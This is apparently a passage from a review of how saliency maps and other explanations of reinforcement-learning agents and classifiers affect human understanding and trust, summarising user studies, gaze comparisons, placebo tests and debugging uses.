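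$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\text{second-highest}_a\,Q(s,a)$$

If the two best actions have Q-values of 9 and 4, the moment's importance is 5. In an empty corridor the values might be 6 and 5.9, so the importance would be only 0.1. The algorithm also skips moments that are too similar to those already chosen.

Half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the video. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a bonus for each correct answer.

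| Moments shown | Object score, without map | Object score, with map | Better agent chosen, without map | Better agent chosen, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Chosen by importance | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

Showing important moments helped people identify the objects, with maps ($p=0.00003$) or without them ($p=0.008$). It also helped them choose the better agent when there were no maps ($p=0.014$). Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task or satisfaction. The results closest to significance were for choosing the better agent from random moments ($p=0.062$) and describing an agent's strategy from important ones ($p=0.088$). People who saw maps were more likely to mention in their descriptions that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man.

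The maps may even have done some harm. With random moments, the average object score was about half as high when people saw maps. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got $p=0.965$, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. This was one of 17 tests and could be a chance result, but summarizing it as "no significant improvement" leaves out the possible harm.

One reason for the small effect is that most people didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Others misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought widely spread highlights meant that an agent was good because it considered more information, when it had not learned what was important. In a 2022 summary of the study, Huber and colleagues add that viewers of an agent's map have to work out how the highlighted area affects the agent's long-term strategy, whereas viewers of an image classifier's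 map only have to recognise an object. The few participants with AI training chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them.

### Agreement with human gaze

Researchers can also compare an agent's map with where people look when they play the same game. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for six Atari games. The agents' maps were made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The human maps came from a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict where an expert player would look.

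Training raised the average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted maps of human gaze from 0.170 to 0.320, but the two still shared only about 10% of their variation. Some of the gap comes from the gaze network, whose predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562.

Within each game, the maps' similarity to human gaze rose with the agent's score (average correlation 0.813). Almost any two things that improve during training will be strongly correlated, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing finished agents trained with different algorithms avoids this problem, and the correlation there was 0.631, so better players do tend to have more human-like maps.

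In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like just before the agent lost a life than in normal play. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent was attending to the right things but making the wrong decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became less human-like before a death, which they interpret as the agent failing to notice what mattered. The Ms. Pac-Man maps may also have become more human-like because a ghost is usually close by when the agent dies, and a nearby ghost stands out to both players and agents. The agent may still not have treated the ghost as a threat.

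Agreement with human gaze makes a map plausible, because the map highlights what a person would have looked at, but it is little evidence that the map is faithful. The gaze network's own output would agree with human gaze better than any saliency map, yet it contains no information about the agent. In Pong, a person watches the ball, while trained agents rely heavily on the opponent's paddle. A faithful map has to highlight the paddle, which would lower its agreement score. Guo and colleagues also point out that eye tracking misses things that players remember or notice without looking at them directly.

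Two recent studies of image classifiers found that how right a map looks can be a poor guide to how faithful it is. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), one method passed a faithfulness check but matched the marked regions of the images worse than a random map did (0.138 against 0.170). Highlighting the centre of every image scored 0.462, almost as high as the best method's 0.466. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared maps that fitted tightly around the signing fingers with blurrier ones that covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. The tighter maps did worse on every measure of faithfulness, and keeping only the areas they highlighted reduced the classifier's confidence by 97.4% on average. Some of that drop may be because a tighter map leaves less of the image visible.

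### Trust when the system is wrong

A useful map should make people trust a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A map can fail to do this and still improve overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of a robot's plans are good. Without a map, its operator approves 90% of the good plans and 50% of the bad ones. With a map, the operator approves 96% of the good plans and 70% of the bad ones. The share of correct judgements rises from 82% to 82.8%, but the share of plans that are both bad and approved rises from 10% to 14%.

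Results are similar for image classifiers. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55.3% found that the maps helped, 29.8% found that they hurt and 70.2% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. In several studies, maps made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, and in one they led medical experts to see disease in normal images. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) used other kinds of explanation and also found that people tended to become more confident in wrong predictions when they were given more explanation.

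Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by comparing the explanation with a placebo. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked people to judge how large a model's error was, and gave them either a written explanation of the case they were judging, an explanation written for a different case, or no explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
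| For this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Real explanations made people more confident ($p=0.002$), and placebos had a similar effect that fell just short of significance ($p=0.051$). However, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people did significantly better on chess puzzle tests after informative explanations than after placebos.

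Few placebo tests of agents' maps seem to exist. An easy one would be to show people a real saliency map from a different moment of the same game. For attention maps, the closest study is a small one in which Pruthi and colleagues tested whether people trusted manipulated maps, but those maps came from text classifiers.

Most driving studies have measured how passengers feel. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays of a car's perception, its attention, or both with passengers on real roads. Showing what the car perceived increased trust and perceived safety, even though it didn't explain why the car acted as it did. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. It also found signs that people trusted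 automated cars too much in general.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 people in a driving simulator that announced reasons for its actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the announcements revealed more perception errors, which vague announcements concealed. A manufacturer that judges explanations by passengers' comfort therefore has a reason to reveal less, although perceived safety did not differ significantly overall between vague and specific announcements.

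### Few studies of spatial maps

User studies of cognitive maps as explanations seem to be rare. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) comes close, using virtual reality to project what influences a robot's navigation onto the scene around it. The hope is that people will then trust the robot as much as they should. But the display is a saliency map placed in the room, not the robot's own memory of the room, which a cognitive map would show. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) draws its explanations from an agent's model of how its environment works. The study randomly assigned 70 people to see these explanations or none, to test whether the explanations helped them find the causes of the agent's failures.

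A direct study could use a robot that researchers have already shown to steer by its decoded map. Before each junction, participants would predict which way the robot will turn. One group would see the decoded map, a second would see it with the charging station in the wrong place, and a third would see no map. If the map helps, the first group should do better than the third, and the second should make the mistakes that the false map implies. The second group's answers would also show how readily people believe a floor plan, which may look more authoritative than a heatmap.

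### Maps as leads for debugging

A map that isn't fully faithful can still help someone who tests what it suggests. Müller found that the benefits of maps were most consistent when people looked for bugs and biases, and the hint-pixel study found a similar benefit for agents. In interviews, professional developers said that saliency maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a model used. If a map wrongly suggests that a robot follows a floor stripe, the developer can cover the stripe, see that nothing changes and drop the idea. Guo and colleagues recommend using their comparison with human gaze in the same way, to find moments worth investigating.

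This works only if someone runs the test. Müller describes developers who found one apparent problem in a few examples and stopped looking for others. Atrey and colleagues' survey showed that researchers are not much more careful. An unfaithful map can also fail to show a problem, leaving nothing to test.

Passengers and other users usually can't run intervention tests, and they can't tell a map made for debugging from one that has passed such a test. Written explanations can make this worse. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written explanations to visualizations increased people's trust and their feeling that they understood. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, reports that users strongly prefer written summaries of an agent's behaviour to demonstrations, but warns that faithfulness becomes harder to judge as explanations become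 more fluent. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025) warns that fake transparency can lead people who remotely assist highly automated vehicles to trust them too much.

One remedy is to score each explanation's quality and show users the score with the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tries this with models that answer questions about images, scoring qualities such as how well an explanation fits the picture. For an agent's map, the score should come from an intervention, such as moving the object the map highlights. A label could then show how often the robot changed course and in which buildings the developers ran the test.
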